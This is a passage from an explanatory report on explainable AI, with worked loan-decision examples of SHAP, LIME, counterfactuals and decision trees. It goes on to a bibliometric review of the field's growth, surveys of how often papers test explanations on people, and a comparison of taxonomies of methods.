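# Explainable AI: the growth of its literature, its taxonomies and its standards of good practice

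## What does it mean to explain an AI system?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which engineers have a program adjust numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. The result is a model, which takes an input such as a loan application and returns an output such as a probability of approval. The model can be accurate even when nobody, including its developers, can tell from the parameters why it rejected one applicant and accepted another.

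People want the reasons for an AI system's decisions for different purposes. A rejected applicant may want to contest the decision or learn what to change before applying again. A developer wants to find faults. A doctor has to decide how much weight to give a computer's diagnosis when it looks odd. Researchers have built many methods to meet these needs, and they differ a good deal in what they provide.

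### The basic terms

A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because it is secret, as Rudin (2018) explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The formula for COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret because it belongs to a company. Neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple connected units, are usually too complex to follow, and publishing their parameters does not help much. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a tiny network to predict law students' grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 weights. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines opacity relative to a person, so a model that its developers can follow may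 still be a black box to the doctor who uses it.

ISO and IEC, which jointly write international standards for information technology, have published an official vocabulary for the other terms in technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under its definitions, an AI system has explainability if a particular group of people can understand the reasons for what it does. An explanation is a rationale or a justification expressed in a form people can understand. A rationale gives one or more causes that affected a decision, while a justification gives something that would be sufficient for the decision, without assuming anything about what the system actually used.

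An example helps to distinguish rationale from justification. An invented bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of approval, and grants the loan if the estimate is 0.50 or above. The average output across all applicants is 0.70. One applicant has a low income and high debt. Someone who knew only about the low income would expect an output of 0.50, or 0.60 if they knew only about the high debt. With both facts, the output is 0.20, so the bank refuses the loan.

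The low income is a rationale for this refusal because it pushed the output down. It is not a justification, since some people with low incomes get their loans. Now suppose the bank has a written policy of refusing anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and this applicant missed one, but the model never receives payment records. The missed payment is a justification because it is enough for refusal under the policy, but it is not a rationale because the model didn't use it. A clerk who cites it has still given an explanation in the ISO/IEC sense, but an applicant who waits a year and reapplies with a clean record will get the same 0.20 from the model.

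Researchers use the word faithfulness for how well an explanation matches what the model actually does. Agreement with a model's outputs is weak evidence about the computation that produced them. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model, with race among its inputs, to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses it.

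The field agrees least on the term "interpretability". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that a model with transparent workings is interpretable and that its workings therefore explain its outputs. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that an interpretable model may still fail to yield a valid explanation. A third group uses "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Rudin distinguishes the terms more sharply, reserving "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly and "explainable" for black boxes with a second, explanatory model attached. ISO/IEC do not separate the terms and use "explainability" as the umbrella term, which is also the simplest usage for a newcomer.

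### Shapley values and SHAP

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. In the loan example the scores are not obvious, because the two facts interact. Learning of the low income lowers the expected output by 0.20 if the debt is not yet known, and by 0.40 if it is. Neither figure is better justified than the other. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the facts could be learned.

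| Order of arrival | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 to 0.50: −0.20 | 0.50 to 0.20: −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 to 0.20: −0.40 | 0.70 to 0.60: −0.10 |
| Average | −0.30 | −0.20 |

So income gets −0.30 and debt gets −0.20. The two sum to −0.50, which is exactly the gap between the average applicant's 0.70 and this applicant's 0.20. For a model with n features the general formula is

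φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the sum runs over every group S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features it is always one half, hence the plain averages in the table.

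Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They showed that among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The scores must sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. A missing feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other features, its score must not fall.

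This uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen how to define the model's output when a feature is unknown. Lundberg and Lee average over the values the feature could take, given the known ones, but they often treat features as independent to make the calculation manageable, even though real incomes and debts are not. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation because twenty features form more than a million groups, so in practice SHAP estimates the Shapley values.

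### Local surrogates: LIME

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this thought into LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black-box model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the most weight on the copies closest to the original. The simple model is called a surrogate. LIME chooses it by

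ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input, f is the black-box model, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models, such as linear models. πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to x, L measures how poorly g approximates f under that weighting, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. The chosen surrogate, ξ(x), is the explanation.

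If each fact about the loan applicant is either kept or withheld, only four copies are possible, and their outputs are the numbers already given: 0.20 with both facts, 0.50 with income alone, 0.60 with debt alone and 0.70 with neither. Put weight 1 on the applicant's actual case, 1/3 on each copy with one fact withheld and 1/9 on the copy with neither. The best linear fit is then

approval ≈ 0.81 − 0.35 (if income is low) − 0.25 (if debt is high)

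The surrogate gives 0.21 for the applicant, close to the true 0.20. With both facts withheld, it gives 0.81 while the model gives 0.70, so it approximates the model well only near the applicant, as it is designed to.

But the scores depend on the weights. Equal weights on all four copies would give −0.30 and −0.20, and would fit the applicant less well, at 0.25. Lundberg and Lee found the only weighting that makes LIME's procedure return Shapley values in general. It forces an exact match both when all features are known and when none is. They describe LIME's own weights as heuristic.

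LIME can expose faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a linear surrogate may not be faithful.

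### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the loan example, suppose that an income below £30,000 counts as low and a debt above £10,000 counts as high, and that the applicant earns £24,000 and owes £15,000. One counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £30,000. Another is that they would have got it with a debt of £10,000. Both are true, and both give the applicant something to aim for.

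Wachter and colleagues find such statements by holding the model fixed and adjusting the input, with one penalty for missing the desired output and another for moving far from the original input. The closest counterfactual therefore depends on how distance is measured. In pounds, the debt change is smaller, at £5,000 against £6,000 for income. They suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature. If this is £8,000 for incomes and £4,000 for debts, the income change comes to 0.75 and the debt change to 1.25, so the rise in income becomes the closest counterfactual. They recommend offering several counterfactuals, partly because the person may be unable to make the closest change.

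A counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts without describing the model's internal logic. This makes it easy to convey but limits what one can infer from it. In the law-school experiment, the search proposed a change of race for Black students and never for white ones, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not show that race was irrelevant. The search can also produce meaningless values. Before the researchers restricted it, it proposed a race of 0.3 on a scale where only 0 and 1 had meaning.

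### A short decision tree

None of this apparatus would be necessary if people could simply read the bank's model. The numbers in the example in fact fit a decision tree, a model that consists of a few questions in sequence:

- Is the income below £30,000? If not, the output is 0.80 and the bank approves.
- If it is, is the debt above £10,000? If not, the output is again 0.80. If so, it is 0.20 and the bank refuses.

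Suppose a third of all applicants have low incomes, half have high debts, and the two are unrelated. One applicant in six then has both, so the average output is 5/6 × 0.80 + 1/6 × 0.20 = 0.70. The figures of 0.50 and 0.60 follow in the same way.

The tree shows that low income and high debt lower the model's output only when they occur together. The attributions obscure this, because scores of −0.30 for low income and −0.20 for high debt look independent. The scores are correct as Shapley values, but an applicant who read them as separate penalties would expect paying off the debt to raise the output by 0.20, when it would raise it by 0.60.

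Readable models can also perform as well as complex ones on real tasks. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors.

### Looking at and into neural networks

Images and text have no tidy features like income, and several families of methods have grown up around the neural networks that process them.

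A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that matter most to a network's classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "dog" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

Concept-based methods explain a network's output using concepts that people have words for, instead of pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents one such method, called TCAV. To test the concept "striped", for example, TCAV takes a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and finds the direction in the network's internal activations (the values its units take for a given input) that separates the two sets. The TCAV score is the share of zebra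 photos for which moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a network without choosing them in advance. A single unit often represents many unrelated concepts, a difficulty that the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, calls polysemanticity. To address it, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope each direction will represent one recognisable concept.

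Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. They often describe these computations as a circuit, which is a set of internal components and the dependencies between them. They test a proposed circuit by altering a component and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, reviews the field's unsolved problems.

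One difficulty in explaining an AI system is distinguishing a label from a mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, concludes that a direction in a model's activations can be easy to label, or useful for steering the model, without being part of the model's normal computation. In one case it discusses, editing the activations changed the answer, but through a pathway that the network had not been using before the edit.

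### Three distinctions

Almost every attempt to classify these methods uses the same three distinctions. Researchers disagree about how to apply them in hard cases, but the common cases are clear enough.

| Method | Inherent or post-hoc | Local or global | What it works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Inherent | Both | Is itself the model |
| SHAP | Post-hoc | Local | Any model; faster versions for certain kinds |
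| LIME | Post-hoc | Local | Any model |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Local | Any model in principle |
| Saliency map | Post-hoc | Local | Models with gradients |
| TCAV | Post-hoc | Global, for a class | Neural networks |

An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for people to understand directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training. One can also apply a post-hoc method to a readable model, as the Shapley calculation above did to a two-question tree. Rudin argues that relying on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions is a mistake. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that readable models are often no less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. This applies well to loan and bail decisions but less well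 to images, where Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define. Kim and colleagues make the practical objection that people who already have a well-performing model may find it costly to start again.

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. One applicant's path through the tree is a local explanation, and the full tree is a global one. Global explanations are hard to build from local ones. Kim and colleagues imagine saliency maps for two cat photos, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. These maps do not show how much ears matter to the class "cat" overall, and someone would have to inspect many more pictures to find out.

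A model-agnostic method works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. A model-specific method relies on the structure of one kind of model, which may make it faster or give it access to the internals. SHAP has a model-agnostic version and others that exploit the structure of linear models or deep networks. Model-agnostic methods cannot distinguish between models that always give the same output for the same input. In the loan example, a second bank might use a tree that splits on debt first and income second but gives every applicant the same result as the first bank's tree. Given the same settings and applicants, LIME and the model-agnostic version of SHAP would return identical scores for the two banks. Finding out which variable a tree splits on first requires inspecting the tree itself.

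## How fast has the literature grown, and what do the papers contain?

### From expert systems to XAI

Programmers tried to make AI systems explain their conclusions long before machine learning became common. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs made of hundreds of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, had two commands for explanations. When the program requested a fact, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were strictly faithful, because they showed the same rules the program ran, but a doctor could read them and still not understand the medical reasoning. William Swartout argued in the early 1980s that a rule can be correct without containing its medical justification, because the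 engineer who wrote it leaves that out. Swartout's XPLAIN system therefore recorded the medical knowledge behind each step of a program that advised on heart drugs.

The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, when Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso used it for part of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which, after a mission, players could ask computer-controlled soldiers about what they had done. The name did not catch on at first. For *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found one paper each for 2004, 2005 and 2006, two for 2017 and 22 for 2018.

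By then machine learning had replaced hand-written rules in most of AI, and systems often contained nothing readable to display. Accounts of the revival usually mention three events from 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme, which began work in 2017. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and entitles people to some information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

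### What set off the surge?

These events happened so close together that yearly paper counts cannot separate their effects, and nobody seems to have tried a proper causal test. Other evidence helps a little in telling the effects apart.

DARPA's programme probably revived the name. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026), in *Multiplex coupling*, searched Scopus, another large database, for journal articles from 2015 onwards with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. The earliest match appeared in 2017, the year the programme began. DARPA's role in the growth of the research itself is less clear, because work under other names began to grow quickly at about the same time. In Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search for "interpretable" AI or machine learning, the number of papers grew slowly up to 2018, when it reached 33, and quickly afterwards. Jacovi (2023), in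 *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, also found a growth spurt outside computer science in 2016, before DARPA's teams had started.

The argument that LIME and its successor SHAP drove the literature's growth rests on citations. In Jacovi's data, LIME receives 1.4% of all the citations that explainability papers in computer science make to other computer science papers. SHAP comes second with 1.0%, and no other paper exceeds 0.6%. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, put the combined citations of the two at over 100,000. Both methods came with free software that runs on almost any model, so a hydrologist or a radiologist could add an explanation to an existing model with a few lines of code. This accounts well for how the literature spread, but not for why so many authors wanted explanations.

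The evidence for the GDPR's influence is weaker. Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations with the regulation in mind, and an early paper on its supposed "right to explanation" is among those that explainability papers in mathematics cite most. But when computer scientists in the field cite law papers, 44% of those citations go to a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", according to Jacovi's data. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their explanations were for, and only three mentioned compliance with regulations. Most of the 34 worked in universities, however, and a survey of banks might have given different results.

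The spread of models whose workings nobody can follow underlies all three events. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attribute the steep rise after 2020 to the use of AI in essential applications, which is plausible. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka connect the rise to transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. That fits the applied literature less well, since much of it explains image classifiers and models built from decision trees. Rawal and colleagues even write that explainable AI has failed to make the comeback one would expect in the age of language models. They cite cost as one obstacle. By default, LIME needs 5,000 additional queries to explain one output and SHAP needs 500, and each query to a commercial language model costs money. The number of papers has kept rising, so their remark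 is wrong about publishing, but they may be right that the standard methods don't suit the newest systems.

### How many papers are there?

The number of papers counted depends heavily on the search. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, found 8,097 publications for 2025 alone. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, spent three months working on their queries with a librarian and arrived at 18,254 papers over about a decade. Shrinivasa and colleagues ended up with 1,521 for a similar period.

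| Count by | Database | What a paper had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science | "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 in 2022; 1,274 in 2023; 1,963 in 2024 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Web of Science | "interpretable machine learning" | 4 in 2014; 960 in 2024 |
| Aria and colleagues | Scopus | "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title; English journal articles only | 3,629 from 2017 to 2025 |
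| Palar and colleagues | Scopus | "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords | 8,097 in 2025 |
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus | "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning", in the title or abstract; English, with preprints, without reviews | 18,254 over about a decade |
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar | At least two of some twenty keywords in the title and abstract, plus papers from curated lists and citations | 5,199 up to the end of 2022 |
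| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex | "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" or "explainability" in the title, abstract or keywords, then cleaning | 1,521 from 2016 to 2025 |

Some paper counts differ simply because one covers a single year and another covers ten. Counts also depend on the search term, even when few authors would insist on a difference in meaning. In Web of Science, "interpretable artificial intelligence" returned 64 papers for 2024, while "interpretable machine learning" returned 960.

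The part of the paper that a search covers matters just as much. A title search using Aria and colleagues' query would miss the LIME and SHAP papers, the two most cited methods papers in the field, because neither title contains a phrase from the query. Searching abstracts can include papers that say little about explanation. If an agronomist trains a model to predict wheat yields and mentions in the abstract that this machine learning model is interpretable, the paper enters Palar and colleagues' count even if only one paragraph of it is about explanation.

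A search restricted to journal articles leaves out most of what the people who invent the methods write, because machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences or as preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review). Preprints make up about a quarter of the papers in Suh and colleagues' set.

Databases also differ in what they cover, and the gap is extreme for mechanistic interpretability. Web of Science returned nine papers with that phrase for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Over roughly the same period, three machine learning conferences alone published more than a hundred papers on the subject, according to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues described below. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka attribute the shortfall to the fact that much of the work appears on blogs and forums and some researchers in the area don't use the term. Their search of PubMed, the medical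 database, mostly returned unrelated papers about diseases, because "mechanistic" is an ordinary word in biology.

Jacovi collected papers the most carefully. Matching a single keyword returned too many irrelevant papers ("Xai" is also a personal name), so the search required two matches. It found 3,101 papers, and 99 of 100 checked at random were relevant. Curated reading lists added 766, a manual review of the 2,000 works these papers cited most added 648, and an automatic search that followed citations added 709. Removing 25 errors left 5,199. The initial keyword search, though careful, had found only about three-fifths of that total. Jacovi notes that the final set still favours computer science and well-cited work.

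Shrinivasa and colleagues' total deserves less weight. Their search returned exactly 3,000 records, which may reflect a download limit, and cleaning removed half of them. Their paper also cites two earlier analyses, one of 4,781 papers from Scopus and one of 13,961 from Web of Science. The second figure is more than three times the sum of Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's counts for 2022 to 2024 in the same database.

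### The rate of growth

A total that is wrong by a factor of three can still give a sound growth rate, provided the query stays the same from year to year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's series for "explainable artificial intelligence" satisfies this condition. If the annual number of papers rises from N₁ to N₂ in t years at a steady rate, the doubling time T is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁) = 2 × 0.693 / ln(1,963/934) ≈ 1.9 years

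Annual output doubled about every 1.9 years between 2022 and 2024, but growth was uneven, at 36% in 2023 and 54% in 2024. Shrinivasa and colleagues cite a larger Web of Science analysis, of 13,961 papers, that shows a similar rise of about 62% between 2023 and 2024. Growth was faster between 2018 and 2022, when the count rose from 22 papers to 934 and doubled about every nine months, though a small count is easier to double.

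AI research as a whole has grown much more slowly than explainable AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI publications in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, doubling about every eight years. In 2024 it rose by 6.3%, compared with 54% for explainable AI. The most competitive venues grew faster. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a doubling about every three years. Over the same ten years, Web of Science hits for "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 to 960, doubling about every fifteen months.

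The comparison is not quite fair because Stanford HAI uses software that assigns papers to AI by their content, whereas the Web of Science series counts papers that use a particular phrase. Some authors who once wrote about "variable importance" now write about "explainable AI", and a phrase count treats that change of vocabulary as growth. As Jacovi observes, the terminology is much younger than the research. I doubt that relabelling accounts for a gap this large, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

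Explainability remains a small part of AI research despite its growth. Moshkovitz and colleagues screened two large 2025 conferences and identified 79 related papers among 2,871 (about 3%) at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 108 among 1,978 (about 5%) at ACL, a language processing conference.

### The spread into other fields

Much of the growth comes from people who apply explanation methods to their own problems. Aria and colleagues mapped 3,488 journal articles by such users. They grouped the articles once by the works they cite, which indicate a shared intellectual starting point, and once by their keywords, which indicate a shared subject. They then checked which groups from the two sets overlapped more than chance would predict.

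One group of 434 articles applies Grad-CAM, a method for making saliency maps, to subjects such as brain tumours in magnetic resonance images and diseased plant leaves. A group of 380 articles uses tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and usually explains them with SHAP. Its subjects include remote sensing and financial fraud. Smaller clusters of keywords concern COVID-19, concrete mixtures and the near-infrared spectroscopy of eggs.

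The largest group, with 475 articles, builds on surveys and conceptual papers about what explanation is. Its only stable connection is to the topic of explainability. The people who apply the methods and the people who debate what an explanation should be therefore write rather separate literatures, even though both use the label XAI. Aria and colleagues found 50 connections, but only 20 held up when they changed the settings of the analysis. Those 20 include the connections of Grad-CAM and the tree ensembles described here.

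In Jacovi's citation data, explainability papers in medicine cite those in computer science much more often than the reverse. Computer science papers also cite psychology papers more often than psychology papers cite them. Computer science thus supplies medicine with methods and takes some of its ideas about explanation from psychology. Jacovi also found that a growing share of papers have authors from two or more fields.

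An article that runs SHAP on a fraud detector may be useful to fraud investigators, but readers rarely learn much from it about how to explain a model. Because the paper counts include such articles, they overstate how fast knowledge about explanation has grown.

### What the conference papers do

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, machine learning conferences where researchers present new methods. They screened abstracts for the words "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine learning models. This left 617 papers. They give the period as 2023 and 2024, although their detailed results for ICLR are labelled 2024 and 2025. They also used the language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what the papers claimed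 to do, but not to judge whether the claims were true.

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrate a practical benefit, such as finding a model's errors | 76% |
| Compare its results with existing methods | 74% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Propose a new measure for evaluating explanations | 17% |
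| Give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The most common topic was concept-based explanation, which includes sparse autoencoders, at 31% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability was next at 19%, followed by feature attribution and saliency maps at 18%. Data attribution, which traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it, accounted for less than 3%. A paper could count under several topics, and many papers on sparse autoencoders probably also count as mechanistic interpretability.

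Mechanistic interpretability's share rose at all three conferences from one year to the next, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. Feature attribution, the main method in the applied journals, showed no such rise. Researchers who develop new methods seem to be moving on from the tools that the rest of the field has just adopted.

Half the papers were described as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models. This looks odd, because Moshkovitz and colleagues class concept-based explanation, mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution as post-hoc. Some concept-based models do have their concepts built in, which would explain part of the discrepancy. The language model may also not have counted a network as a black box once researchers had looked inside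 it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model's coding by drawing 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answering them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%). A sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 70% and 96%. It also includes little more than one check per question, so it cannot show which questions were coded less reliably.

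The model's errors matter a lot for rare features. If its error rate were 12% on every question, it would label 12% of papers as containing user studies even if none did. The actual figure was 11%, so the errors must be unevenly distributed, and the model was probably more reliable on this question than on average. The result was also stable, between 9% and 11% at each of the six conferences. The large shares are more reliable. Even with many errors, papers that propose methods would far outnumber papers that define what the methods are for.

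Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, producing methods before settling what they should achieve. About 20% of the papers emphasised theory, but the theory mostly concerned side issues. Deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did very well, but they argue that it had a clear sign of progress in its improving predictions on shared test sets, and that explainability has nothing comparable. I find this fairly persuasive. Three-quarters of the papers do compare their results with earlier methods, but without an agreed definition of a good explanation, a better score may not mean much.

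User studies are somewhat more common elsewhere. The same procedure gave about 19% for the CVPR papers and 20% for the ACL papers, though both samples were small. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not cover human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common. They suspect that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive.

### How many papers test their explanations on people?

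Suh and colleagues give a far lower figure than 11%. They searched the titles and abstracts of their 18,254 papers for terms that suggest an evaluation with people, such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation", and found 253 papers. Three people with a background in the field scored each one. Sixteen were off topic, 109 contained no human evaluation and 128 did. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, hence the claim in their title that fewer than 1% of papers validate explainability with humans.

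The division is correct, and the paper's few errors are harmless. The published papers and preprints that Suh and colleagues list add up to 18,233, which is 21 short of their total, and they give the share of on-topic papers with an evaluation once as 54%, which is correct, and once as 56%. The inference is less reliable, because they read only the 253 papers that matched their second search. They assumed that the other 18,001 had no human evaluation because the search terms didn't appear in their titles or abstracts.

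That search was narrow. It required "human", "user" or "end-user" just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", but did not include "study". An abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" or says "we interviewed twelve radiologists" would not match unless it also contained one of the required phrases. Since "user study" is the standard term, the search must have missed many papers.

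*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) supports this suspicion. It covers 82 papers, all but two from 2019 or later. If Suh and colleagues' 128 were close to complete, healthcare alone would have produced nearly two-thirds as many user-centred evaluations as all fields together.

The two percentages also have different denominators. The 617 conference papers are mainly about explainability, and the language model answered questions about what each of them claimed. Suh and colleagues' 18,254 papers include any with a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning" in the abstract, so many of them are applications. Some of these don't need a user study. If a chemist uses SHAP to find which properties of an alloy affect its strength, other chemists can check the finding directly. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but believe that such papers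 are a small minority, which is doubtful given how widely the methods have spread in the sciences.

They note that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the share only to 7%, which is not far from the 11% at the machine learning conferences. Nauta and colleagues' earlier review of some 300 papers found that about one in five included evaluations with users. The true share depends on which papers one counts, and 0.7% is best read as a lower limit, but every one of these surveys puts the share well below half.

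Another figure from the same study is more reliable because it comes from papers that the researchers did read. Of the 237 on-topic papers with words such as "user feedback" in the title or abstract, 109, or 46%, tested nothing on people. Some of their authors held that the method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others used human data to train the system, or compared its explanations with labels that people had supplied earlier, but didn't show anyone an explanation.

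The 128 papers that involved people varied a good deal in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many used students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, the test was to ask participants whether they found the output explainable, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with obvious flaws.

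## How do taxonomies sort the methods, and why do they disagree?

Many authors have tried to organise this literature with a taxonomy, a set of categories or dimensions for sorting the methods. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviewed more than 70 surveys of the field, most of them from 2019 or later. A newcomer who reads two such surveys may find the same method under different headings and not realise that the headings mean nearly the same thing.

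*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines how this happens in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain, propose or refer to a taxonomy. Speith picked papers that seemed representative and did not search systematically, so the review is good evidence that taxonomies conflict but weak evidence of how often they do. The papers as a whole share only the three distinctions from the introduction: inherent or post-hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Beyond those, Speith finds four ways of building a taxonomy.

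### Four ways to build a taxonomy

A functioning-based taxonomy sorts methods by how they get information out of a model. Speith's example is a 2019 taxonomy by Samek and Müller. One of its categories covers perturbation methods, which alter the input and record how the output changes. RISE, for instance, dims random patches of a picture and checks how far the classifier's confidence falls. Another category covers methods that use the model's structure, as saliency maps use the gradients of a neural network. A third, meta-explanation, covers methods that aggregate explanations from other methods. SpRAy, which Schwalbe and Finzel describe, seems to fit here, since it clusters the heatmaps of many pictures to find patterns in a classifier's behaviour.

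Speith adds two categories from a 2020 review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The first, architecture modification, simplifies the model itself, for example by swapping one kind of layer for another. The second extracts examples, such as training cases that the model classifies with unusually high or low certainty. A functioning-based taxonomy suits people who want to develop new methods, because it shows which principles others have already tried.

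A result-based taxonomy sorts methods by what they produce. McDermid and colleagues (2021) use three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. Someone choosing a method for a product can start here, because they usually know what kind of explanation the product's users need. Speith suggests that most people can quickly understand feature scores and examples, whereas surrogate models are for readers with a solid background in machine learning. That seems too general, because anyone can follow a surrogate that is a tree with two questions, like the bank's tree in the introduction.

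Knowing how a method works is not enough to tell what it produces. Perturbation can yield feature scores or a surrogate model, and a surrogate can also be derived from the structure of the model being explained. Speith concludes that a reader needs to know both how a method works and what it produces.

A conceptual taxonomy classifies each method by several separate criteria. The core criteria are the three familiar ones that Speith calls stage (inherent or post-hoc), applicability (agnostic or specific) and scope (local or global). An author can add more criteria without changing the rest. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, read more than 200 papers that propose new methods, then added the format of the explanation to four criteria from earlier work: scope, stage, the type of problem (classification or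 regression) and the type of input data.

| Output format | Example | Strength or weakness, according to Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A score for each input feature | Compact, but many people find numbers dull and hard to understand |
| Rules | "If the income is low and the debt is high, refuse" | Structured but still intuitive; useful to system designers and developers |
| Textual | A sentence naming the features that identify a bird | Intuitive for the general public |
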